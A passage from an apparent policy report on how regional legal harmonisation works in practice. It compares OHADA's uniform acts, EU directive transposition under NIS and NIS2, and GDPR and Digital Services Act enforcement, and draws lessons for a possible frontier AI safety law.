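There is much less evidence on how the acts have fared since the evaluation. In an interview in the first issue of OHADA's newsletter (OHADA, 2026), its permanent secretary, Mayatta Ndiaye Mbaye, says that a law has effects only if people know it, understand it and apply it. Mbaye still lists computerizing company registers among the means needed to modernize how the law is applied. In May 2026, at the request of the Cameroonian authorities, two OHADA officials taught judges in Yaoundé about a reform of the debt recovery act that the ministers had adopted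 in October 2023.

OHADA's finances are in worse shape than its legislation. According to allAfrica's *Lomé veut écrire une nouvelle page du droit des affaires africain* (2026), the ministers who met in July had members' contributions on their agenda, and OHADA's heads of state had not held a conference for thirteen years. The same ministers adopted six texts and recruited three judges, L'Union's *61e session de l'OHADA* (2026) reports. OHADA can thus keep making rules while its members are slow to fund the training and software that would help people use them.

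Some of the harsher assessments come from the Democratic Republic of Congo, which joined OHADA in the early 2010s. *L'impact du droit OHADA sur le droit national congolais des affaires* (2024) argues that membership has not brought the expected development and that investors remain unconvinced, citing the president's search for them during much of his first term. This is weak evidence about the law itself. Investors had other reasons to stay away, and the 2018 evaluation lacked the data to build a synthetic control for the country.

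The West African monetary union may offer a better comparison, since all eight of its member states belong to OHADA. The union also makes "uniform laws" for banks, but each state has to enact the common text itself. Its ministers adopted a new banking law in June 2023. Three years later, Koné (2026), in *L’intégration normative à deux vitesses de la nouvelle loi uniforme*, described the result as integration at two speeds. We would expect this if OHADA's acts enter into force on time because they are directly applicable, rather than because they are uniform.

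### Offences without punishments

OHADA depends most plainly on national governments in criminal law, since Article 5 of the treaty leaves them to set the punishments for offences that a uniform act defines. In *Le fondement juridique de la responsabilité pénale du dirigeant social* (2015), Moukala-Moukoko, a senior Congolese magistrate, explains this split as a concession to sovereignty, because governments that had handed over their business law were unwilling to hand over the power to punish as well. The split conflicts with the basic principle that a criminal court may impose only a penalty that a law already provides. Until a state sets the penalties, its judges can punish the conduct only if their ordinary penal code already covers it.

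States were slow to act. Senegal passed a law on penalties in 1998, Cameroon in 2003, the Central African Republic in 2010, Benin in 2011 and the Republic of Congo in 2013. The article sets no deadline, and a government has little to gain from hurrying.

Accounts of this period usually say that five of the 17 states had complied, but they disagree about which five. Moukala-Moukoko counts the five just named. *Contentieux des sanctions pénales*, a commentary on a 2012 court ruling, lists Gabon as the fifth and describes Congo's bill as still before parliament. Congo is missing from that list because its law came only in June 2013, but timing does not explain why Moukala-Moukoko omits Gabon. An official list that OHADA's then permanent secretary published in May 2017 (Sossa 2017, in *OHADA Criminal law*) includes both countries, so the figure in 2015 was probably at least six.

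That official list has nine states: Benin, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, Congo, Gabon, Guinea, Niger and Senegal. Niger and Chad had joined it that spring, while revising their penal codes. It omitted Togo, which had already included OHADA offences in its new penal code of November 2015, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the list. Another reader added in December 2017 that Côte d'Ivoire had just passed a law, and Mali seems to have acted at about the same time. The best available count is therefore nine confirmed states and probably twelve by the end of 2017. The other five, Burkina Faso, Comoros, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Equatorial Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, may have legislated since. Readers were still asking the secretariat for an updated list in 2020.

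Even on the generous count, almost a third of the members had not met the obligation more than two decades after they founded OHADA. The secretariat had written a model law and could urge governments to copy it, but it does not seem to have had any stronger means of persuasion.

The states that did act chose very different punishments. Moukala-Moukoko compares their sentences for falsely claiming that investors have subscribed or paid for a company's shares, an offence defined the same way everywhere.

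| State | Prison | Fine (CFA francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | 3 to 10 years | 2 million to 10 million |
| Central African Republic | 1 to 5 years | 1 million to 5 million |
| Senegal | 1 to 5 years | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Cameroon | 3 months to 3 years | 500,000 to 5 million |
| Congo | 6 months to 2 years | 100,000 to 10 million |

The shortest prison term in Benin is as long as the longest in Cameroon. In Senegal, a judge may impose only a fine, which can be as low as 100,000 francs (about €150). The 2012 commentary reports that legal scholars feared OHADA would end up with "penal havens" and "penal hells" inside a single legal area. With AI rules, such differences would revive the competition between states that a uniform law is meant to prevent, since a developer could settle where the penalties for breaking the common rule are lightest.

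States can also bypass the common definition. The same commentary discusses the former chairman of the port of Douala, a publicly owned company in Cameroon. The OHADA companies act has its own offence of misusing company assets, but the Cameroonian courts convicted him under the national penal code of embezzling public funds. That offence can carry a life sentence, and the courts sentenced him to fifteen years. OHADA's common court refused to hear the appeal because the treaty excludes decisions that apply criminal penalties, a position that CCJA (2015) confirms.

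A bloc could avoid much of this by writing an administrative fine into the regional text instead of creating a crime and leaving 17 parliaments to set the sentence. It would still need an authority in each state, or a central one, that is able and willing to impose the fine.

### Is OHADA law foreign law?

Critics have long argued that OHADA has more fundamental problems than missing decrees. They say it copied Western, especially French, models, chose identical laws when Africa's diverse societies needed looser harmonization, and produced rules remote from how most people do business. Some quote Montesquieu's view that one nation's laws would suit another only by great chance. Twenty-five years after OHADA's founding, critics considered its record unflattering.

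OHADA (2023), in a booklet for its thirtieth anniversary conference, answers that many uniform acts now leave room for national legislation because the states differ, and that the common law is gradually finding a place beside the dominant civil law tradition. This is a concession to the critics, and it means OHADA has been moving slightly towards the more flexible model. The minimum capital rule is an example of how that can work.

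French origin alone cannot explain which provisions failed, because banks readily adopted the collateral reforms, which also drew largely on French law. Banks already had a use for those reforms, while the trader status relied on a welfare system that most member states did not have. This difference fits the transplant effect that Pistor and colleagues described. But the critics are right that the collateral act mainly benefited large firms, often with foreign partners, and did less for small traders.

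The simplified stock corporation, which the 2014 act also borrowed from French law, shows that adoption can depend on familiarity with a legal form. It caught on in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, but in Niger, where lawyers considered its contractual freedom risky, only eight such companies registered in 2016. The evaluators met few in Cameroon, one of them a small cocoa business whose French partners had insisted on the form.

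Language can also be an obstacle, as in Cameroon, which has English-speaking regions with a common law tradition. In June 2026 the head of its bar association was still discussing with OHADA how to make the acts better known in English. A judge who cannot easily read an act, or the rulings that interpret it, is unlikely to apply it the same way as a colleague in Dakar.

Most OHADA members inherited French law, so it is hard to test whether familiarity with that law drives compliance. The clearest exceptions are Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony, and Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish one. Neither had reported a law lowering minimum capital by 2017, and neither was on the secretariat's list of states with criminal penalties. But the same is true of Comoros, which France once ruled, so small and overstretched administrations may explain the pattern just as well.

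## How well do EU member states carry out directives?

Unlike an OHADA uniform act, an EU directive can become law on a different day in each member state. The states nearly always transpose it eventually, but usually late. The EU has no comparable figures on whether officials and companies then follow the national law.

### From deadline to inspection

Officials first compare the directive with existing national law. A ministerial decree can close some gaps, but others need a statute. In federal or regional states, several legislatures may have to act, as the European Parliament noted in *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026). By the deadline, the government must notify the European Commission of the national rules.

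Commission staff check that the national rules a state sends them cover the whole directive. If they don't, or if the state has sent nothing, the Commission can open infringement proceedings. Staff then check whether the rules require what the directive requires. This conformity check takes longer because staff have to read each provision alongside the rest of that country's law. Only the Court of Justice can rule definitively that a state has failed to carry out a directive correctly.

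Application continues for as long as the law is in force. The Commission learns of failures at this stage largely from complaints.

### The Single Market Scoreboard

The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard provides the main statistics on the earlier stages. The latest edition covers 1,022 directives and counts what states had notified by 5 December 2025.

The transposition deficit is the share of directives for which a state has not notified complete national rules. It averaged 1.1 percent, or about eleven directives per state, up from 0.8 percent a year earlier. Spain had the most directives outstanding, with 27, followed by Poland with 21. The conformity deficit, the share of directives that states have transposed incorrectly, was also 1.1 percent. The Commission has proposed a target of 0.5 percent for both. Only 13 states met the older 1 percent target for transposition, down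 from 22 the year before.

The average delay for overdue directives fell from 11.9 months to 9.7. This was partly real progress, since the number of directives that at least one state had left unfinished for two years or more fell from 19 to 12. But many directives had also fallen due shortly before the count, and their short delays lowered the average.

The 1.1 percent figure is a poor measure of how states treat a new directive, because most of the 1,022 directives are old and states dealt with them long ago. If all 27 states missed the deadline for one new directive, the average deficit would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. For the seven directives that fell due in the last three months of the period, the deficit was 61.9 percent.

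States continued to miss deadlines in 2026. In *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, the Commission announced letters to states that had missed recent deadlines for 15 directives. All 27 states had failed to fully transpose the new directive on the energy performance of buildings, and 23 had missed the deadline for the one on environmental crime. Fourteen were late with a probably uncontroversial update to the checklist for roadside inspections of vehicles carrying dangerous goods. Only three were late with a directive on testing plant varieties.

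A bloc that adopted an AI safety directive should therefore expect a figure closer to 61.9 percent than to 1.1 percent on the day after the deadline. These figures count a state that has transposed nine tenths of a directive the same as one that has transposed none of it, so the gap in the law may be smaller than it looks.

### What the Scoreboard leaves out

The conformity deficit depends on how many cases the Commission brings. The Commission had 291 open cases about incorrect transposition. Dividing these by the number of directives times the number of states gives about 1.05 percent, which matches the published figure after rounding. If the Commission opened fewer cases, the deficit would fall even if no national law improved. It opened 92 new cases in the latest year, 40 the year before and 161 in 2019. Its staff are still checking many notified laws, some of which will turn out to be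 incorrect.

The Single Market Scoreboard's transposition and conformity deficits do not measure whether member states apply directives. A state can copy a directive correctly into national law, notify the Commission on time and hire no inspectors to enforce it, and the Scoreboard will still show no transposition problem.

Environmental law accounts for 36 percent of single market infringement cases, according to the European Commission's *Enforcement tools*, yet it is not among the five policy areas with the largest share of incompletely transposed directives. Many of the environmental cases must therefore come from national laws that transpose directives incorrectly or that authorities don't apply. The European Parliament cites an estimate that failures to implement EU environmental law cost €180 billion a year.

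SOLVIT, a free service run by national administrations and the Commission, helps people and businesses when an authority in another country breaches their EU rights. It received 7,941 complaints in 2025, up 22 percent, and 3,612 of them fell within its remit. The increase may be partly because more people have heard of SOLVIT. But each valid complaint concerns an authority that got the law wrong in an individual case, and transposition figures don't include such errors.

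The European Parliament wants the Commission to stop concentrating on formal transposition and to measure whether EU law achieves its aims. It also complained that the Commission published no annual report on the application of EU law for 2024, for the first time since 1983. The Parliament found gaps in the data on regulations too, so directives may look worse than regulations partly because the Commission counts failures to carry out directives more carefully.

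### Why states fall short

In *Complying with Europe* (2005), Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib, Miriam Hartlapp and Simone Leiber followed six labour law directives, on subjects such as working time and parental leave, through the 15 countries that were then EU members, a total of 90 cases. Only some of the failures to comply happened because governments resisted at home what they had failed to block in Brussels. Others came from overstretched or inattentive ministries, misreadings of the directive, and unrelated political disputes that held up the national bill.

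One study sorted the countries into three types. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, governments usually treated compliance as a duty that outweighed domestic objections. In a second group, including Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, compliance depended on whether the directive suited the governing parties and the main interest groups. In a third, including France, Greece and Portugal, ministries tended to neglect a directive until something forced them to act, often a case brought by the Commission.

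Falkner and Treib later looked at four countries that had joined in 2004 (Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia) and added a fourth type, the "world of dead letters". These countries passed reasonably good laws, but their courts and inspectorates did little to enforce them.

The types are based on labour law from about twenty years ago, and I would not use them to predict which states will comply with an AI directive. Denmark, Finland and Sweden all missed the 2024 deadline for NIS2, the EU's current cybersecurity directive, by more than six months.

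Researchers have struggled to establish statistically why some member states comply with directives better than others. In *How Robust Are Compliance Findings?*, Angelova, Dannwolf and König (2012) compared published quantitative and qualitative studies and found that few of the usual explanations held up across them. One difficulty is that researchers define compliance differently. Some measure how quickly a state transposes a directive, while others count infringement cases, and a country can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

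Legal compliance with directives seems to be a poor guide to practice. *Decoupling practical and legal compliance* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2016), which examined both law and practice in 27 member states, supports this view, as do earlier case studies. A government may pass a required law it dislikes and then let officials ignore it, or it may support the law but have an administration too weak to apply it.

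But in *When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations* (2018), the same three researchers found that the people who implement EU rules often do better than national law requires. This happens more where the public supports the policy, and it can be a response to incomplete or ambiguous national rules. An inspector or hospital manager who finds the national text unclear may follow the directive instead. Frontier AI rules would benefit from this only if developers and officials wanted them to work.

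The newer member states show why legal incorporation of directives and their application in practice need separate measures. Quantitative studies find that Central and Eastern European members do better than older members at incorporating directives into national law, as Zhelyazkova and Kaya note in *Decoupling Superficial from Substantive Compliance in the Enlarged EU*. But case studies such as Falkner and Treib's describe a wider gap in the newer members between that law and what officials do.

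### How much does capacity matter?

Politics and priorities seem to matter more than state capacity in passing the national laws that directives require. Nine states have both a high transposition deficit and a high conformity deficit, including Bulgaria and Hungary but also Germany, France, the Netherlands and Austria, which have plenty of government lawyers. Norway is outside the EU but bound by most single market rules. It had only six directives outstanding, but they were 34.9 months late on average. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, had the same transposition deficit as Norway, 0.7 percent.

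The European Parliament points out that many EU laws refer to technical standards and detailed Commission rules that are still in draft when the law is adopted, so states can't fully transpose these laws on time. Such delays have little to do with capacity or disagreement. An AI safety directive would be especially prone to them, because standards for testing frontier models are still developing.

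Capacity probably matters more for application, which needs trained staff year after year. The Commission reports that staffing in the SOLVIT centres worsened in 2025 while complaints rose. But even here, capacity is hard to separate from politics in rich countries, because a government that gives an authority too few inspectors has usually chosen to spend the money elsewhere. I would not extend this evidence or Tallberg's findings to West Africa.

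### Gold-plating

Business groups and officials use the word "gold-plating", usually as a complaint, for national rules that go beyond what a directive requires. But a minimum directive sets only a floor so that member states can go further.

Researchers distinguish between how many rules a state adds to a directive and how strict those rules are. If a directive requires AI developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days, a state that shortens the limit to three days makes the rule stricter without adding new ones, while a state that keeps the limit but demands two extra forms adds rules without clearly making anyone safer. Both states are gold-plating, which means going beyond the directive's minimum requirements, but only the shorter deadline clearly serves the purpose of that minimum.

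Besides adding to companies' costs, the extra rules can delay the national law, because they give parliament more to argue about. In France, for example, the Senate added a clause to the bill transposing NIS2 to stop the state from forcing messaging services to weaken their encryption. The directive does not require such a clause. Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*, reported that a disagreement over encryption lay behind the bill's latest postponement, although the official reason was a crowded parliamentary agenda.

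Gold-plating also makes it hard for voters to know whom to blame for a rule. In a 2016 agreement, the EU institutions asked states to identify any additions unrelated to the directive they are transposing.

### What went wrong under NIS

Cybersecurity is probably the closest EU precedent for an AI safety directive. Its rules also require companies to manage technical risks and quickly report serious incidents, and its authorities also compete with private employers for experts.

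The EU adopted its first directive on the security of network and information systems (NIS) in 2016. Member states had to transpose it into national law by 9 May 2018, and that July the Commission opened cases against 17 of the 28 for missing the deadline.

The bigger problem was that NIS let each state decide which companies counted as "operators of essential services" and therefore owed the main duties. A 2019 Commission report found that the number of operators ranged from 20 in one state to 10,897 in another. Some states left out major hospitals, while another covered almost every healthcare provider. States also gave their authorities very different resources. The Commission concluded that states had been very reluctant to penalize companies that broke the rules.

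NIS set minimum duties but did not set a minimum for which organizations had to meet them, so a state could comply while covering hardly any. An AI directive that let each state decide which models count as frontier models would have the same flaw.

### What NIS2 changed

The EU replaced NIS with NIS2 in December 2022. NIS2 is still a minimum directive, but it leaves the states much less to decide.

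| | NIS (2016) | NIS2 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators that each state identified, plus some digital services | Generally all medium-sized and large organizations in 18 sectors, and some smaller ones |
| Security measures | A general duty to manage risks | A general duty plus ten minimum measures, such as backups and supply chain security |
| When to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that |
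| Fines | Each state decided | The maximum for the most important organizations must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| May states go further? | Yes, except for some digital services | Yes |

States have used the freedom that NIS2 leaves them. Belgium, for example, requires its most important organizations to undergo regular security assessments, which NIS2 does not require of all of them. Ireland plans to have twelve sector authorities under one lead authority, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026).

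The EU has twice treated digital companies that operate across borders differently from hospitals and power companies. NIS barred states from imposing extra security or reporting requirements on cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces. Under NIS2, the Commission has set common technical requirements by regulation for cloud providers and several other kinds of digital company, and most of these companies answer to the authorities of the state where they have their main establishment. Frontier AI developers are much more like these companies than like hospitals, so the cybersecurity precedent is not a straightforward argument for minimum harmonization.

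The main establishment rule also weakens one of the arguments for letting states go further than a directive requires. Under this rule, a cloud provider deals with one national authority instead of 27, but a state with strict rules can't apply them to a provider based elsewhere. If an AI directive used the same rule, a state's stricter law would not protect its residents from a model whose developer was based in a more lenient state.

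### How late was NIS2?

States had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2, and only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania met the deadline, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 28 November the Commission sent letters to the other 23 (*Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*). By May 2025, Greece, Malta, Romania and Slovakia were off the list, and the Commission sent a second warning to the remaining 19, which are named in *Commission calls on 19 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*.

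Five states (France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain) still had no national law implementing NIS2 in March 2026, according to Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026). In July the Commission took all but Luxembourg to the Court of Justice and asked for fines. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* put the delay at more than 20 months.

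The Dutch upper house passed its law soon afterwards, on 7 July, and it took effect on 15 August, Gemeente.nu reported in *Cyberbeveiligingswet en Wet weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten treden op 15 augustus in werking* (2026). France's National Assembly approved its bill on 17 November by 464 votes to 64, but the two chambers still had to agree on a common version, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). Ireland published its bill only in December. Spain had not sent a draft to parliament by March. All pending Spanish bills lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in October, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), so any bill on NIS2 will have to go through a new parliament.

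Parliamentary time, elections and disputes over additions seem to explain this order better than a lack of money does. Croatia and Lithuania were on time, while France and the Netherlands, which are among the richest members and have well-established cybersecurity agencies, took about two years longer.

A lawyer at Pinsent Masons said that the lack of national laws was hampering businesses' efforts to comply. The Commission's technical regulation for cloud providers applied directly in every state, but it was of limited use because the duties it spelled out came from the directive, which most states had not yet transposed.

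Slow transposition is a particular problem for a field that changes quickly. Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law* notes that the Commission proposed amendments to clarify NIS2 on 20 January 2026. Several states had not yet transposed the original directive by then. Several generations of frontier AI models could be released and replaced in the time it took to adopt NIS2, wait for the deadline and get the last states to transpose it.

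An AI directive may face less delay than NIS2, which covers thousands of organizations and the work of many ministries. Rules for a handful of frontier developers could be shorter. But states have also been late with short technical directives, such as the one on the checklist for dangerous goods, so even a narrow AI directive could be late.

The authorities' work begins only once the national law is in force. In France, the number of organizations with stronger cybersecurity duties should rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, and the national cybersecurity agency will have to supervise them. The Dutch law covers between 8,000 and 10,000 organizations, but only 2,942 had registered by the evening of 13 August 2026, according to *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)* (Monterie, 2026).

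## Did replacing a directive with a regulation even out enforcement in the EU?

NIS2 stalled because most member states were late in passing the laws it called for. A regulation mostly avoids that step. Data protection is a good example of what this gains, because the EU governed it first by directive and then by regulation. The rules now take effect everywhere at once, but national authorities still apply them very differently, and a few authorities handle most of the big cases.

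### One text, with gaps

The 1995 Data Protection Directive set goals that states' laws on personal data had to meet, and the EU ended up with 28 such laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive on 25 May 2018 and has applied directly since.

The GDPR is not fully uniform. Member states may choose the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to an online service's use of their data, and they may add conditions for health and genetic data. They also had to pass some supporting laws. Slovenia did not do so until December 2022, and its data protection authority could not impose GDPR fines before then. The missing criminal penalties in OHADA left a similar gap in enforcement.

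Companies complain less about these national options than about authorities that interpret the same words differently. Many of those consulted for the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) blamed fragmentation mainly on these differences. Authorities in three states, for example, each took a different view of the legal basis for using personal data in a clinical trial. Some authorities also publish national guidelines that conflict with the EU-wide ones. The Court of Justice can settle such questions, but usually only after a national court refers one to it.

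### How the one-stop-shop works

Many companies handle the data of people in all 27 states. To spare them 27 investigations, the GDPR created the one-stop-shop, in which one national authority leads each cross-border case. That authority is in the country where the company has its main establishment, usually its EU headquarters.

Suppose a woman in Vienna complains about a social network with its headquarters in Dublin. The Austrian authority passes her complaint to the Irish one, which investigates, shares its findings with the other authorities concerned, and then sends them a draft decision. Those authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection, for instance that the fine is too low. If nobody objects, the Irish authority adopts the decision. Otherwise, it can revise the draft and circulate it again.

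If the Irish authority rejects the objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national authorities. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and the Irish authority must then adopt a final decision that follows the Board's. An authority that thinks its residents need urgent protection may take measures on its own territory for up to three months.

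Most cases never reach the Board. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026) counts 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions under the one-stop-shop in 2025, and no disputes that required a binding decision. The Board takes this as a sign of growing consensus. Authorities may also be objecting less because objecting is slow and expensive.

The Board had issued nine binding decisions in such disputes by the time of the Commission's 2024 report, and all nine required the lead authority to change its draft. Some of the changes were large. The Irish authority had proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, but it imposed €225 million after the Board's decision in 2021. In July 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of European data to the United States. The Board required one, and in 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta a record €1.2 billion.

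The Irish authority went to court over parts of three other binding decisions, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

### The share that falls on Ireland and Luxembourg

A company in effect chooses its lead authority when it chooses its EU headquarters. Most of the largest technology companies have chosen Ireland, and Amazon chose Luxembourg. Together the two countries have little more than 1 percent of the EU's population.

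By November 2023, authorities had imposed about €4.2 billion in GDPR fines. Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion and Luxembourg for €746 million, together 84 percent of the total. Almost all of Luxembourg's share came from one fine on Amazon in 2021. Ireland's total has since reached €4.04 billion, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The EDPB's figures for 2025 cover the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the GDPR. This is a selection.

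| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| Luxembourg | 7 | €216,000 | €31,000 |
| Sweden | 3 | €23,000 | €7,800 |

Ireland and France imposed 88 percent of the €1.16 billion total. Ten of the 30 countries imposed less than €100,000 each.

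Nearly all of the French figure comes from two fines, €325 million for Google and €150 million for Shein, mainly for breaking rules on cookies. Those rules come from the ePrivacy Directive, which, unlike the GDPR, has no one-stop-shop, so the French authority could act directly against companies with their EU headquarters in Ireland. In this case, national rules based on a directive gave a willing authority more freedom to act than the GDPR would have.

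The Irish authority's fines also reach the state only after a court confirms them, and companies often challenge them in court. WhatsApp challenged the Board's 2021 decision as well, and in February 2026 the Court of Justice was still ruling on whether WhatsApp could bring that challenge.

### How long cases take, and who works on them

The Commission reports median complaint-handling times of 1 to 12 months, with Ireland at 3. These figures cover complaints of every kind, many of them simple, while large cross-border inquiries take years. The Irish authority opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China in September 2021 and concluded it in April 2025, with a fine of €530 million. At the end of 2025 it had 87 statutory inquiries, 53 of them cross-border, according to the law firm William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year*.

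Staff shortages are part of the explanation. In 2020 the Commission was already warning that Ireland and Luxembourg might need more resources than their populations alone would warrant, according to Insurance Journal's *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (2020). Ireland responded by increasing its data protection authority's staff by 79 percent between 2020 and 2024, the fastest growth in the EU. The authority started 2024 with 213 people, according to Euronews' *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role* (2025), and ended 2025 with 295.

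Ireland's Data Protection Commission received €29.1 million in 2025. The German authorities together already had €94.8 million in 2021, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, though Ireland spends several times as much per resident as Germany did. The Irish budget is generous for a country of five million people but small for a regulator of companies with hundreds of millions of European users. Irish taxpayers fund the regulator, while most of the people it protects live elsewhere. Alesina and colleagues modelled this spillover problem, which persists under a directly applicable regulation.

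Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for about €10 million more for 2026, and the government promised an extra €3 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). New cases rose by 45 percent in 2025 to 16,160, partly because people now use AI to write complaints.

Resources have improved in most other states too. Between 2020 and 2024, all but two authorities gained staff and budgets grew by more than half in 13 member states, although Greece cut its authority's budget by 15 percent. But only five authorities told the Board that they had enough people. In interviews by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which the Commission cites, authorities named low pay, heavy workloads and limits on choosing their own staff as the main obstacles to recruiting and keeping people. They also find it hard to compete with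 private employers for technical experts.

Capacity also affects who has a say in other countries' cases. Every authority has a vote on the Board, but smaller ones told the agency that their size kept them from participating fully. In 2023, Germany's authorities devoted the equivalent of 26 full-time staff to the Board's work, Ireland's 16 and France's 12. By November 2023, German authorities had raised 101 of the 289 objections to other authorities' draft decisions, while authorities in nine member states had raised none.

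### Do authorities enforce the same text equally?

Total fines are a poor test of how evenly the law is enforced. Ireland has the biggest companies, so its fines would be far larger than Slovakia's even if all the authorities worked equally hard. Some differences also come from national procedure. Denmark's authority cannot impose fines itself and has to go through the courts. Denmark's total for 2025 was €13,300, roughly the fine that a district court imposed on the furniture company ILVA in a case that began in 2018.

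A more telling comparison is what authorities do with the complaints they receive. In 2022 the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and the Dutch one 13,133. Spain issued 774 decisions with a corrective measure, such as a fine, a reprimand or an order to comply, while the Netherlands issued 17. Authorities may count complaints differently, and some settle many of them informally, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a forty-fold difference is hard to explain by definitions alone.

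The Netherlands is also a rich country with a capable administration, so the difference probably reflects priorities as much as capacity. The GDPR gives an authority wide discretion to decide that guidance or a few large cases do more good than hundreds of small decisions. The same seems to be true of Sweden, which imposed three fines in 2025. For data protection, the prediction drawn earlier from Chayes and Chayes holds only in part. Enforcement stayed uneven, as they would expect, but the differences do not closely follow money and expertise.

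### Repairing the procedure

Although the GDPR's text was uniform, authorities had different rules on which complaints to accept, what a complainant could see and when a company had to be heard. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains that these differences hampered the one-stop-shop.

The EU responded with a second regulation that covers only procedure in cross-border cases. It sets common criteria for admitting complaints, gives complainants and companies the same procedural rights across the EU, and lets authorities close simple cases early. Under the deal the Parliament and the Council reached in June 2025, an investigation should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Under those limits, the TikTok inquiry would have been well over a year late.

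The Commission identified the problem in 2020 and proposed the regulation in July 2023. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 26 November 2025, and it will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). By then the GDPR will have applied for almost nine years. The deadlines may help, but the regulation gives no authority more staff, and an understaffed authority could meet a deadline by investigating less thoroughly.

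### Direct supervision under the Digital Services Act

For the largest online platforms, the EU also changed who enforces the rules. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. The Commission alone enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. National authorities supervise smaller services.

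The European Commission's list of these services, updated on 6 November 2026, has 28 entries. Of these, 17 belong to companies based in Ireland, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and, since August, ChatGPT. A one-stop-shop like the GDPR's would again have given most of the work to one small country.

The Commission has imposed three fines so far.

| Company | EU base | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken |
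|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ireland | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu | Ireland | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress | Netherlands | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |

The Temu and AliExpress fines were for poor risk management. The European Commission (2026) called Temu's failure to assess its risks properly a particularly serious infringement and gave the company three months to submit a plan to fix it, which the Commission accepted in October. According to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026), AliExpress was at fault for how it handled the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods, and said it would appeal.

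In other cases the Commission has accepted companies' commitments and made them legally binding. In August 2024, 105 days after the Commission opened proceedings, TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. On 30 November 2026 the Commission did the same with Meta's commitments to simplify reporting illegal content. Meta must carry them out within four months.

Three days later it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but its assessment stayed largely the same through its first four annual reports, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). A company can thus file a risk assessment every year while doing little about the risk, and the regulator will notice only if someone there reads the assessments closely. Regulators will need to read frontier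 AI developers' risk reports just as closely.

The three fines took 19 to 28 months, against 43 for the Irish inquiry into TikTok, but the comparison makes the Commission look faster than it is because its slower cases are still open. The proceedings it opened in April 2024, which led to the scam findings, have yet to produce a final decision. The Commission also chooses its cases, while a data protection authority has to deal with every complaint it receives.

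The Commission also has more resources for enforcement. The Irish authority told its government that 270 Commission staff worked on the Digital Services Act alone, with a budget of €55 million, while its own 280 staff handled all of its work on €29.4 million. The authority was asking for more money at the time, so it had reason to pick a striking comparison. The Commission can charge the platforms an annual fee to pay for their supervision, which the Irish authority cannot do.

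### How much did the change of instrument matter?

A strict before-and-after test is not possible because the Board and its statistics date only from 2018. Several other things also changed at around the same time as the law.

Fines rose sharply under the GDPR. The directive had left penalties to the states, and some set them very low. In October 2018 Britain's authority fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the maximum under its pre-GDPR law. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A directive could also have required states to set their maximum fines at or above a similar level, as NIS2 later did.

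Authorities also grew before most of the new workload could have reached them. Insurance Journal reported that their staff rose by 42 percent and their budgets by 49 percent between 2016 and 2019. The public began to pay attention too. By 2024, 72 percent of people in the EU had heard of the GDPR, and authorities were receiving more than 100,000 complaints a year. Meanwhile, the companies they regulate had become some of the largest in the world, which raises any fine based on turnover.

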